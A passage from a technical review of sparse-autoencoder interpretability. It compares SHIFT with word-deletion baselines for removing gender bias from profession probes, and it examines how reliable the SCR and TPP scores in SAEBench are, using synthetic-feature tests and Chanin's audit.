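| Word deletion | 4 | Yes | 86.5% | Not reported |
| Word deletion | 1 | Yes | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Whether word deletion matches SHIFT depends on what we want to know. Someone who just needs an unbiased classifier can choose any layer, so for them, deleting words and probing layer 1 is as good as SHIFT. It also takes far less work, because it needs no SAEs and nobody has to read 67 latents. But Hua doesn't explain the choice of layer 1. If it was chosen because it scored best on balanced data, the method used information that SHIFT doesn't.

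A test of whether SHIFT does more than delete words should compare both methods at the same layer. Word deletion always trains a new probe, so the fair comparison is SHIFT with retraining, which is 6.6 points better at layer 4. This means SHIFT removed something at that layer that Hua's deletions left in place.

First names are a likely candidate. Hua's list doesn't include them, but the circuit contained latents for gendered names. At the embedding, "Alison" and "Maria" are separate tokens that each appear in few biographies, so a probe can learn little from either. By layer 4, the model may have given all women's names a shared feature, which a probe could learn easily. If so, SHIFT went further than deleting pronouns, but a longer word list might do the same.

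The deletions may also have done some damage themselves. Sentences without subjects are unusual text, and their effect on the activations could grow from layer to layer. Running the layer 4 probe on the scrubbed biographies of De-Arteaga and colleagues, which also lack first names, would help decide between these explanations. Running SHIFT at layer 1 would complete the comparison. Hua did neither, so we still don't know how much SHIFT outperforms word deletion at a given layer.

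Hua also tried a probe on only the embeddings of a different model, without using any of the network's layers. After word deletion, the probe reached 92.7%, while an oracle trained on the original balanced text reached 89%. Training on biased data should not beat training on balanced data, and Hua notes that this happened with one particular random seed. Gaps of three or four points on this task are probably not very meaningful.

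### Why a few words are enough

A short calculation explains how a probe can classify biographies without any help from the network's layers. Let a biography have T tokens, x_1 to x_T, and let e(x_t) be the embedding of the token at position t. The probe multiplies the average embedding by its weights w and adds the constant b. Because multiplying an average by w is the same as averaging the products,

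w·(1/T) Σ e(x_t) + b = (1/T) Σ w·e(x_t) + b.

The product w·e(x_t) depends only on the token at position t, so we could compute it once for every token in the vocabulary and store the results in a table. The probe averages these scores over the biography. It is therefore a bag-of-words classifier, and shuffling the biography's tokens would not change its output.

Suppose a positive average means "nurse", b is zero, and training on the ambiguous set gave these scores: 3 for "she", −3 for "he", 2 for "patient", −2 for "research" and 0 for everything else. A male nurse's biography has 20 tokens, including "he" twice and "patient" twice. Its average is (−6 + 4)/20 = −0.1, so the probe misclassifies him as a professor.

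If we delete "he", 18 tokens remain and the score is 4/18 = 0.22. If we ablate embedding latents until "he" scores zero, the score is 4/20 = 0.20. Both edits correct the mistake, and their scores differ only because we divide by a different number of tokens.

The same holds for any ablation at the embedding. A latent's activation there depends only on the token, so zeroing it can only change some words' scores in the table, regardless of how the researcher chooses the latents.

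The probe in the SHIFT experiment uses layer 4, where this is only part of the story. The activation at position t is now the embedding plus the sum of the layers' updates, u_t, and the probe's score becomes

(1/T) Σ w·e(x_t) + (1/T) Σ w·u_t + b.

The first term is still an average of word scores. The second can reflect context, including gender the model infers from several words together. Ablating a latent at the embedding affects both terms, because the later layers no longer receive that latent's contribution.

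The biographies make word scores especially effective. Hua reproduces a nurse's biography that contains "she" four times, "her" once, and some form of "nurse" five times. After deletion, the text still calls her Alison and describes her as "the mother of two", so any reader can tell that she is a woman. The probe does not need that evidence, because "nurse" is more frequent and more reliable.

Hua's other example, about a male professor, contains "he" and "his" once each, but "professor" twice and "university" four times. In such texts, the gender cue is mostly in a few very common words, while many words point to the profession. Without the pronouns, the ambiguous set no longer pushes the probe strongly towards gender.

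Word deletion leaves such other signs of gender in place, yet at layer 1 it passes the test as well as SHIFT does. Passing the test therefore isn't evidence that a method has removed the concept of gender rather than only gendered words.

### Does success in a late layer show more?

If embedding ablation only changes word scores, an ablation in a later layer might be better evidence. The embedding result of Karvonen and colleagues mentioned earlier belongs to a wider comparison of ablation sites in Pythia-70M:

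| Where they ablated latents | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Layers 0–4 | 84% |
| Layers 3–4 | 81% |
| Layers 3–4, running list only | 79% |
| Embedding and layers 0–4 | 88% |
| Layer 4, running list only, one TopK SAE | 90% |

All the rows except the last use standard SAEs like those of Marks and colleagues. The last uses a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. Karvonen and colleagues did slightly better with one TopK SAE, at the layer the probe uses, than with sixteen standard SAEs.

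Ablating either the embedding or the later layers gives most of the possible gain, and ablating both adds little more. Some overlap is unavoidable because even an oracle reaches only about 93%. But we would also expect overlap if both ablations removed the same pronouns, first where they enter the network and then later, while they are still in the running list.

With standard SAEs, ablation achieved less at later layers. One possible reason is that attention has by then copied information from "she" to other tokens, so more latents contain it. Another is that the SAEs differ in quality. Marks and colleagues report that their embedding SAE uses only about 3 latents per token and leaves 4% of the variance unexplained, while their SAE for the running list at layer 4 uses 61 and leaves 12% unexplained. Zeroing a few latents is therefore a more complete edit at the embedding than at layer 4,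 whatever kind of information the later layers contain.

The 90% from the TopK SAE is not evidence of concept-level removal, although it appears to suggest that a better dictionary can overcome this problem. Latents at layer 4 can simply detect words, since the layers add to the embedding instead of replacing it. A layer 4 latent that is active only on "she" makes the same kind of contribution to the probe's score at each "she", so ablating it has much the same effect on the probe as deleting the word.

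Such latents exist even near the end of a network. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a more efficient method of finding circuits to trace latents through GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers. They found a latent for words ending in "-self" in layer 12 and traced related latents back to layer 8. In the sentence "He said that himself was hungry", the layer 12 latent had an activation of 1.35 on "himself" and zero on every other token. The activation fell to zero when the researchers replaced "himself" with "him" or "he".

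One of the related latents, in layer 11, responds to "himself" but not to the other "-self" words. A person applying SHIFT would probably ablate it as a gender latent, but the edit would remove only one word. These examples show that a latent deep in a network may represent nothing more general than a word. They don't show how common such latents are in Pythia-70M, because Yin and colleagues studied a different model and picked examples that were easy to interpret.

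The layer 3 latent that makes "husband" and "née" more likely is some evidence on the other side, because it seems broader than any single pronoun. But Karvonen and colleagues report only profession accuracy on biographies that still contain their pronouns, so we can't tell how much of the 90% comes from latents like it.

### Marks's reply

Samuel Marks, the original paper's first author, agreed with Hua's main point that a simpler technique can match SHIFT on this task when given the same resources. He then distinguished two things that such a test can establish.

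The first question is whether the method works as intended. SHIFT could have failed because the ablations left so much gender information behind that the classifier learned the same thing as before, but the accuracy after retraining shows that this didn't happen. The second question is whether the method beats simpler alternatives, and here he accepted that word deletion had refuted the claim. He thinks people often underrate this second question.

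Marks also questioned whether SHIFT would work on tasks where word deletion fails. Such tasks are easy to imagine, and he anticipated the defence that there is no reason to expect SHIFT to fail on them too. He found this defence shaky, since SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it was essentially equivalent to deleting gendered words. If so, we should expect it to fail wherever word deletion does. He considered the results without embedding latents "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally, and thought that only tests on other tasks could settle the question.

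The layer 4 comparison supports him slightly more than that, since SHIFT did better there than Hua's word list. But the list was short, and without the missing controls we can't tell whether SHIFT removed gender that the model had inferred from context or just removed more gendered words than the list did.

Marks mentioned a smaller advantage of SHIFT, which is that reading a classifier's latents can expose a cue nobody had noticed, whereas deleting the right words requires already knowing what the classifier is wrongly using. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers had created the correlation with gender themselves. A simpler method would probably have found the correlation too. If we trained a bag-of-words classifier on the ambiguous set, "she" and "he" should be among the words with the largest weights. SHIFT would therefore have this advantage only for cues that a short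 list of words does not reveal.

Elsewhere in the discussion, Marks was unsure that interpretability had helped to discover anything here. He was impressed that SHIFT could remove a known cue without labelled data that isolates it. He thought the success of word deletion showed the task was easier than expected, and it lowered his confidence that SHIFT would work on harder ones. It did not undermine the argument that such problems exist and that few other techniques can address them. A sceptic doubted that they would arise often in practice, because the effort of interpreting a model could go into collecting better data instead.

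The sceptic's objection is strong for biographies, where male nurses are easy to find. It's weaker where people cannot reliably produce the missing labels. For example, a classifier may have learned either which answers are correct or which answers its human judges believe are correct. Telling the two apart requires examples that someone knows the judges got wrong.

### What later work has added

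Word deletion has not become a standard baseline. In June 2026, Yin and colleagues repeated the biography task with larger models and compared their method with SHIFT, CBP, a probe on selected latents and an oracle, but not with word deletion.

The task barely separates these methods on a larger model. On Pythia-70M, SHIFT with retraining was 21 points ahead of CBP in the worst group. On Gemma-2-9B, which is more than a hundred times larger, CBP reached 91.5%, SHIFT with retraining 90.3% and the oracle 90.5%. CBP, which is based on twenty keywords, therefore does as well there as SHIFT, which requires SAEs and a human reader, and neither has room to improve because both are about level with the oracle.

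SHIFT also gets its result differently in the larger models. On Gemma-2-9B, profession accuracy was 77.1% after ablation alone and 96.0% after retraining. On Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 72.8% and 94.2%. In Pythia-70M, most of the improvement came from ablation, but in the Gemma models ablation seems to disturb the activations so much that the old probe no longer fits them well. The score after retraining therefore depends heavily on what the new probe can learn from biographies in which gender still predicts profession.

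Marks suggested the Amazon reviews as a better dataset for comparing SHIFT with word deletion. Karvonen and colleagues had already used them for SCR, an automated version of SHIFT. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a word-deletion baseline for that task. There is no short list of sentiment words to delete, but one could train a bag-of-words classifier on the star ratings and use its weights to choose the words. One could then delete more and more of the most heavily weighted words and see whether removing latents still gives a better classifier than removing words.

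## Automated scores built on probes

In the SHIFT experiment, people examined 67 latents to repair one classifier. Doing the same for 200 SAEs would mean examining more than 13,000 latents, so SHIFT in its original form is too slow for comparing SAEs. In 2024 Karvonen and colleagues automated SHIFT and derived two scores from it. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) measures how much ablating latents repairs a biased probe. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) measures how much ablating one class's latents harms that class's probe without harming the others.

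Until then, researchers had judged SAEs mainly by sparsity and fidelity. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. Fidelity is how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. An SAE can do well on both even if its latents mix several concepts.

Marks and colleagues wanted to repair the classifier, but SCR uses it only to grade the SAE. This change of purpose affects how the scores should be read.

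### Ranking latents by attribution

Both scores normally use a single SAE, at the layer where the probe sits, and apply the probe directly to the SAE's output. This makes each latent's contribution easy to calculate. A latent with direction d_a and activation a adds a × d_a to the output, so it adds a × (d_a·P) to the score of a probe with weights P. Karvonen and colleagues define the latent's attribution for a concept c as

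I(a, c) = (d_a·P)(a_pos − a_neg),

where a_pos is its average activation on texts with the concept and a_neg its average on texts without it.

Suppose a positive probe score means "woman", and a latent for "she" has d_a·P = 0.5. If its activation averages 1.2 on women's biographies and 0.1 on men's, its attribution is 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. A latent for commas might also have d_a·P = 0.5 and average 2 on both groups. The comma latent adds more to every score than the "she" latent does, but its attribution is zero because it doesn't help tell the groups apart.

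The formula is exact for a linear probe on the SAE's own layer. Zeroing the "she" latent narrows the gap between the two groups' average scores by 0.55. SHIFT needed an approximation because its latents were spread over several layers.

The formula also favours latents for common words. A latent that responds to mentions of giving birth might have d_a·P = 1 and an activation of 3 in one out of a hundred women's biographies and zero everywhere else. Its a_pos and its attribution would then both be 0.03. Such a mention is very strong evidence of gender, yet the latent would rank far below the one for "she". Since SCR and TPP ablate only the top-ranked latents, sometimes as few as five, they will tend to ablate the latents for frequent words first.

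### Choosing latents with a judge or with a probe

Karvonen and colleagues tried two ways of selecting the latents for SCR. One imitates SHIFT but replaces the person with a language model. It takes the latents with the largest attributions to the biased probe, positive or negative, and has Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate from 0 to 4 how strongly each one relates to each concept. The prompt contains the five texts, out of 10,000 web samples, that activate the latent most and the five tokens the latent makes most likely. SCR then ablates the latents rated as unrelated to the attribute the classifier should keep. Claude often gave related latents a 0, so the researchers counted any latent rated 1 or higher as related.

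They checked the judge against 60 examples that they had labelled by hand, and revised the prompt where the ratings differed. They report the agreement as Cohen's κ,

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. After the revisions, κ was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. For example, two raters who agree on 80% of latents, when chance alone would give 64%, have a κ of 0.16/0.36 = 0.44. The researchers' minimum was 0.4, so the gender ratings only just passed. They also seem to have measured agreement on the same examples they used to revise the prompt, in which case the judge may do worse on new latents.

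A more accurate judge still wouldn't distinguish latents that detect a single word from latents that detect a concept. The highest rating requires most of the example texts and promoted tokens to be clearly related to the concept. A latent that is active only on "herself" meets that standard just as well as one that responds to any sign that a person is a woman.

The other method, which doesn't require a judge, trains a separate probe to predict the spurious attribute and ablates the latents with the largest attributions to that probe. This is similar to the "feature skyline" in the SHIFT experiment, but automated, and it uses the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to do without. A high score from this method is therefore not evidence that a person could have found the right latents unaided.

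These automated scores are fast and inexpensive to compute. SCR scores before and after filtering by the judge had a correlation of 0.81, and TPP scores had a correlation of 0.88. Karvonen and colleagues therefore left the judge out of SAEBench to avoid its cost and possible biases.

On the biographies, however, the gender labels come from pronouns, so this method may mostly select latents that detect pronouns.

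### The SCR score

After the ablation, the researchers measure the biased probe's accuracy on the balanced set, without retraining it. The score is

SCR = (A_abl − A_base)/(A_oracle − A_base).

A_base is the biased probe's accuracy before ablation, A_abl is its accuracy afterwards, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired attribute. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the repaired probe is as accurate as the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation lowered the probe's accuracy.

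The accuracies that Marks and colleagues reported for SHIFT without retraining give

(88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6/31.1 ≈ 0.86.

SHIFT closed 86% of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle.

Dividing by the gap allows comparisons between tasks of different difficulty, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. In the SHIFT experiment, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.03. If the oracle were only 8 points better than the biased probe, one point would change the score by about 0.13.

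SCR also uses average accuracy, which can hide poor results for a single group such as male nurses.

More seriously, a method that only handles a short list of words could score about 0.8 on this task. In Hua's reanalysis, ablating only the ten latents at the embedding raised profession accuracy to 85.6%. By the same formula, that is an SCR of 0.76, or 89% of SHIFT's score with all 55 latents. Deleting pronouns and titles gave 86.5% at the same layer, which corresponds to 0.79, although Hua trained a new probe after the deletion, which SCR does not involve.

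### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that researchers can make coincide, which few datasets have, while TPP needs only texts sorted into classes. For each class, researchers train a probe to distinguish it from a mixture of the others, then find the latents with the largest positive attributions to that probe. They ablate one class's latents at a time and test every probe after each ablation.

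Let A_j be the original accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_ij its accuracy after the ablation of class i's latents. The 2024 paper defines

TPP = max_{i=j}(A_ij − A_j) − max_{i≠j}(A_ij − A_j),

and SAEBench replaces each maximum with a mean:

TPP = mean_{i=j}(A_ij − A_j) − mean_{i≠j}(A_ij − A_j).

As printed, both formulas make a loss of accuracy negative, so a good SAE would get a negative score. The intended quantity must be the drop in accuracy, A_j − A_ij. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes the SAEBench version as the drop for the targeted class minus the average drop for the others.

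Here is an example with four professions. All the numbers are invented, and they show drops in accuracy in percentage points.

| Latents ablated | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe | Dentist probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Architect | 2 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Attorney | 8 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| Dentist | 0 | 0 | 2 | 28 |

The drops on the diagonal, where the latents match the probe, average 18 points, and the other twelve average 2 points. The SAEBench version therefore gives 18 − 2 = 16 points, or 0.16. The earlier version, expressed in terms of drops, subtracts the largest mismatched drop from the largest matched one, which gives 28 − 8 = 20 points, or 0.20.

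The mean is better because it depends on every class. If ablating the attorney latents had no effect on the attorney probe, the SAEBench version would fall to 0.13, while the earlier version would stay at 0.20.

TPP is as open to token-level shortcuts as SCR is. Dentists' biographies often contain words like "dental" that rarely appear in the other biographies. Deleting those words would lower the dentist probe's accuracy and barely affect the other probes, which is the pattern that raises a TPP score.

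One result in *SAEBench* fits this worry. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights. SCR was much higher for the trained model, as one would hope, but TPP was higher for the random one. A model with random weights has learned no concepts, but its activations still depend on which tokens a text contains. Simple probes on those activations reached 84% accuracy on a range of classification tasks, compared with 94% for the trained model.

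Karvonen and colleagues caution against reading this as a flaw in TPP, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy and the score is meant for comparing SAEs on the same model. But a lower starting accuracy leaves less room to fall, so it doesn't obviously explain a higher score. Weaker probes may be easier to disrupt. Either way, a model can produce high TPP scores without learning what a profession is.

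### How the probe's training changes the test

SCR works only if the biased probe relies on both gender and profession. A probe that used only gender could not recognise professions once gender was removed, and one that used only profession would have no bias to remove.

The balance differs between models. As described earlier, probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender and probes on Gemma-2-2B mostly on profession, so Karvonen and colleagues reversed the test for Gemma. The results after ablation are the best they obtained with any SAE:

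| Model and pair | Attribute removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor/nurse | Gender | 77% → 52% | 72% → 91% |
| Pythia-70M, architect/journalist | Gender | 86% → 53% | 63% → 88% |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor/nurse | Profession | 64% → 83% | 86% → 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect/journalist | Profession | 69% → 94% | 80% → 55% |

In the last row, the classifier ended up predicting gender almost perfectly. SCR scores for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B can therefore reflect different tasks, even with the same biographies.

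The probe's training settings also matter. With a large batch size, meaning many texts per weight update, the probe on Gemma-2-2B stayed below 55% accuracy on gender. With smaller batches, it learned a more even mixture of the two attributes. A high learning rate, which makes each update larger, made the bias vary in both strength and direction. Karvonen and colleagues settled on batches of 16 texts and a learning rate of 0.001, and chose pairs of classes for which the probe reached at least 60% accuracy on both attributes.

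SAEBench keeps these two settings but trains the probes for 20 passes through the data instead of 5. It averages SCR over eight pairs, four of professions and four of product categories, so that the result doesn't depend on a single pair.

The researchers had to do some tuning, since they needed to create the bias before they could remove it. But they favoured smaller batches partly because these separated the SAEs more clearly, and they increased the number of ablated latents until the differences between SAEs became statistically significant. These choices make the scores good for telling SAEs apart, but they don't show that an SAE with a higher score is better.

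### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues included SCR and TPP in SAEBench because they doubted that any one number could capture the quality of an SAE. It has eight measures:

- how faithfully the SAE reconstructs activations at a given sparsity
- how well a language model's descriptions of latents predict when they are active
- how well a probe does with only one or a few latents
- how often a specific latent takes over part of a general one's job, called feature absorption
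- SCR
- TPP
- RAVEL, which tests whether an edit can change one fact about an entity and leave others alone
- unlearning, which tests the removal of dangerous knowledge

They used it on more than 200 SAEs they had trained themselves, covering seven designs, three dictionary sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and a wide range of sparsity. Each SAE reconstructs activations from a middle layer of either Pythia-160M or Gemma-2-2B. All of them were trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in score should reflect the design of the SAE and not its training data.

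Researchers adopted the two scores partly because they are fast to compute. After a one-time setup, SCR takes about six minutes per SAE on a consumer graphics card, and TPP takes about two.

SAEBench groups both scores under disentanglement, the separation of independent concepts. Karvonen and colleagues argue that zeroing latents tests both completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures the whole concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts use different latents. In SCR, zeroing an incomplete set leaves the probe biased, and poor isolation damages the attribute the probe should keep. In TPP, completeness produces large drops on the diagonal of the table above, and isolation produces small drops elsewhere.

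The argument holds for the information the probe uses, but not for the whole concept. If a biased probe detects gender only through "she" and "he", zeroing the latents for those two words removes all of its bias, and the set of latents looks complete. Latents for "husband" or pregnancy could remain active without affecting the score. The evaluation also adds the SAE's error term back unchanged.

#### The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs

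The Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, was the clearest winner. An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations using its whole dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE also learns to reconstruct them using only the first part of the dictionary, and using a series of larger parts that each contain the one before. The earliest latents therefore have to cover broad patterns, and later ones can add detail.

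Among the largest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures, including SCR and TPP, in the usual range of sparsity. They led other designs by 30 to 40% on SCR and feature absorption. They were slightly worse than some other designs at reconstruction, so a ranking based only on sparsity and fidelity would have put them in the middle.

The advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active per token, and it didn't appear at all in the SCR results for Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that small models represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for such tests.

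#### Larger dictionaries

For most SAE designs, SCR fell as the dictionary grew. Karvonen and colleagues ablated 20 latents in their main comparison, whatever the size of the SAE, and most SAEs with 65,000 latents scored lower than those with 4,000. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved as they grew. The basic ReLU design also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, but it started from the lowest scores of any design.

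The researchers favor feature splitting as the explanation, in which a larger SAE divides one broad latent into several narrow ones. A small SAE might have one latent for "she", while a large one has separate latents for "she" at the start of a sentence, after a comma and before a verb. Twenty latents therefore cover less of the concept in the large SAE.

A simpler possible explanation for the decline is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. The researchers tested this by varying the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500. The decline persisted in most designs, which counts against that explanation. Their earlier results were less clear. Karvonen and colleagues took each TopK SAE's best score with 10, 50, 100 or 500 ablated latents and found no clear advantage for wider dictionaries, but they didn't report a clear disadvantage either.

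Training may also explain some of the drop, because every SAE was trained on the same amount of data and a larger dictionary may need more. But SCR and TPP also fell with size in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained by other researchers, with up to a million latents each.

If splitting causes the fall in SCR, the fall reflects how many latents a large SAE uses for the evidence in the test, which may be mostly pronouns in the biographies. A Matryoshka SAE could score higher because one of its latents covers "she", "her" and "herself" together. That would be an improvement over three separate latents, but it wouldn't show that the latent also responds to a biography without pronouns.

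#### Where SCR and TPP disagree

SCR and TPP favour different levels of sparsity. SCR is usually highest when 20 to 200 latents are active per token, while TPP tends to keep rising beyond 400, where SAEs are usually harder to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that very sparse SAEs have to pack several concepts into each latent, which harms separation. But that should lower SCR as well, and they found the difference confusing. At the least, it means that "disentanglement" in SAEBench covers more than one property.

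### Use in later papers

Later papers have used the scores to support broader claims about SAEs. *Aligned Training* (2026) introduces a new way to train SAEs and uses SCR to test whether the resulting latents are useful in practice. On Pythia-160M, it reports better SCR scores than standard training at every sparsity tested. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly better up to about 110 active latents per token and worse above that.

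The paper interprets a high SCR score as meaning that the spurious attribute is "surgically removable without collateral damage to the target concept". That claim is too strong, because an ablation can destroy some information about profession and still raise profession accuracy if it removes enough of the bias.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, studied what happens to SAEs when a language model trains repeatedly on its own output. They trained five generations of Pythia-160M, each on text from the previous one, and compared them with models trained on the same amount of real text. By the fifth generation, SCR was worse than in the comparison models for most numbers of ablated latents, while TPP was about the same or differed in either direction. Gupte and colleagues used probes on a few latents as their main evidence and SCR and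 TPP only as a supplement, which is sensible when the two scores disagree.

More training data can also lower the scores. Karvonen and colleagues checked in 2024 whether SCR rises as an SAE trains. On average it did, reaching 85% of its final value in the first tenth of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a counterexample on a larger model, Qwen3-8B. An SAE trained with a data budget of 5 million had an SCR of 0.282 and a TPP of 0.303. With a budget of 500 million, an SAE of the same design had scores of 0.180 and 0.247, although its reconstructions were slightly better. Feature splitting could explain the drop if it continues during training, but so could a fault in the scores.

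The two scores conflict most sharply in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tested two SAEs for Pythia-70M on the professor and nurse biographies. The first SAE had the higher SCR (0.10 against 0.02), but the second had the higher TPP (0.19 against 0.11). Resampling the test data 200 times left both differences clearly above chance. The paper adds that both scores reward selective ablation, which is easier when an SAE has fewer latents in use. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* has since advised against using either score.

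## Synthetic data with known features, and audits of the scores

To know whether a high SCR or TPP score means a good SAE, we would have to compare the SAE's latents with the features the language model uses, but nobody knows what those features are. Researchers therefore also generate artificial activations from features they choose, train SAEs on these activations, and check how well the SAEs recover the features. In May 2026, David Chanin used such data in the audit where he advised against using either score.

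### Building activations from known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built the generator behind the audit. It has 16,384 features, each a fixed random direction of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is a weighted sum

a = Σ c_i d_i + b,

where d_i is the direction of feature i, c_i is its strength in this sample (zero if the feature is absent) and b is constant. About 34 features are present in an average sample.

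With 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles. On average, a feature and its closest neighbour have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction. At that similarity, a feature with strength 5 also adds 0.75 along its neighbour's direction, as if the neighbour were weakly present. Many researchers think language models crowd their features together in a similar way, which they call superposition.

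The generator first selects which features are present in each sample. It draws a random number for each feature and compares it with that feature's threshold. The thresholds are set so that the most common feature appears in 40% of samples and the rarest in 0.05%. The random numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to occur together.

It then applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which form 128 trees, each with one root, 4 children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A feature can be present only if its parent is, and no parent can have two children present at once. If the parent were "animal", the children could be "dog" and "bird". A child's strength also scales with its parent's. If the parent has strength 6 instead of its usual 5, a child's strength of 4 becomes 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.

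Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents. To measure quality, they pair each latent with a different true feature and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also compute an F1 score, which measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature and penalizes both false alarms and misses.

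The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an F1 of about 0.88, while probes trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most common features reached 0.97. The probes had the advantage of labels, but the gap still matters because every feature in this data is a direction, as SAEs assume. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a language model. The Matryoshka SAEs scored highest despite poor reconstruction, as they did in SAEBench.

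### What the artificial data leave out

The generator produces no text, so its data contain no pronouns or paraphrases. Each feature has one direction and is either present or absent. Token-level shortcuts can't occur in these data, so tests on the data can't detect them.

The feature hierarchy most closely resembles a concept with many forms. For example, a parent feature could represent "woman" and its children "she", "mother" and so on. A researcher could then fit a removal method on samples that contain one child and check whether the parent is still detectable in samples that contain another. Neither *SynthSAEBench* nor the audit includes such a test.

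Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions. They also don't know how many features a real model has or how strongly those features correlate, so they had to guess the settings.

Artificial images are closer to real data, because a real network processes them. *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, a project page, describes images that vary independently in layout, shape and stroke. Removing one direction from a vision model's activations with INLP lowered the accuracy of the concept's probe, but a classifier for the 18 combinations still did well. The page attributes this to redundant copies of the concept in the network. For layout and shape, the reason may be simpler, since each has three values and it can take two directions to tell three values apart. Removing more directions damaged all the concepts.

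### Erasing red from a colour autoencoder

*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026) describes a much smaller test bed, a network that compresses colours to four numbers and then reconstructs them. During training, an extra loss term pulled about 83 labelled examples of red, out of 96,064 samples, towards the first of the four axes. The researchers therefore knew in advance where to find red, which nobody knows for a concept in an ordinary language model.

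They first erased red by removing the part of each activation that pointed towards it. The reconstruction error for red rose from 0 to 0.28, close to the 0.25 they expected if red came out as mid-grey. The error for orange also rose somewhat, but the errors for lime, purple and cyan did not.

They then tried to make the removal permanent by zeroing the weights that read and write the first axis. This damaged cyan as well as red. The damage to each colour matched the prediction from geometry less closely with this method (R² = 0.37) than with the first (R² = 0.99).

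The researchers explain that nothing had kept other colours off red's axis. In their plots, cyan, the opposite of red, appears to be at the negative end. If red were at 0.9 on this axis and cyan at −0.6, the first method would leave cyan unchanged because it removes only positive values, but zeroing the weights would set both to 0. Ordinary projection would also have damaged cyan, because it removes both positive and negative values.

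A third version had five axes and extra loss terms that pushed every colour, including red, off red's axis early in training. Red later returned to it. Zeroing the weights then left cyan intact, and R² was 0.98.

A test of specificity should therefore include the opposite of the removed concept. Researchers can check every hue when the concepts are colours, but nobody can list every concept in language that an edit might damage.

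### One SAE, five runs

Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, covers six measures from SAEBench, which Chanin helped write. The first test scored the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. The SAE, from the Gemma Scope collection, has about 65,000 latents and takes its input from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Score | Latents ablated | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation | Smallest reliable difference |
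|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 0.039 |
| TPP | 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 0.039 |

Variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The last column gives the threshold by which two SAEs' scores must differ, if each SAE is tested once, for us to be 95% confident that the SAEs differ. The threshold is 3.93 standard deviations, because the difference between two noisy scores has √2 times the standard deviation of one, and estimating the standard deviation from only five runs requires a multiplier of 2.78. For TPP with 50 latents, the threshold is nearly as large as the score.

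Chanin points out that TPP's percentages are high partly because its scores are close to zero. With ten latents, TPP's standard deviation is about the same as SCR's, but this doesn't help much in practice because scores near zero leave little room for differences between SAEs.

The most consistent measure was a set of probes that each use only a few latents, which varied by 0.2%. Chanin attributes this to the measure's 113 datasets and the careful tuning of each probe. SCR and TPP, by contrast, use two text collections. SCR may have another source of noise, because the gap it divides by also changes from run to run.

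Repeating the tests and averaging five runs per SAE lowers the threshold from 3.93 standard deviations to about 1.5, according to the audit's formula (the paper gives 1.0, apparently by mistake). For SCR with ten latents, the lower threshold is a difference of 0.012.

### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction and probing improved throughout. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP fell in all four SAEs. With ten ablated, TPP rose in all four, but SCR fell in two, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

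This seems to contradict Karvonen and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that both scores rise during training. But they trained for only 200 million tokens and included the untrained SAE as a starting point, while Chanin measured the trends after the first 100 million tokens. Both results can be right if the scores rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found that SCR and TPP drop with more training data, which fits this pattern.

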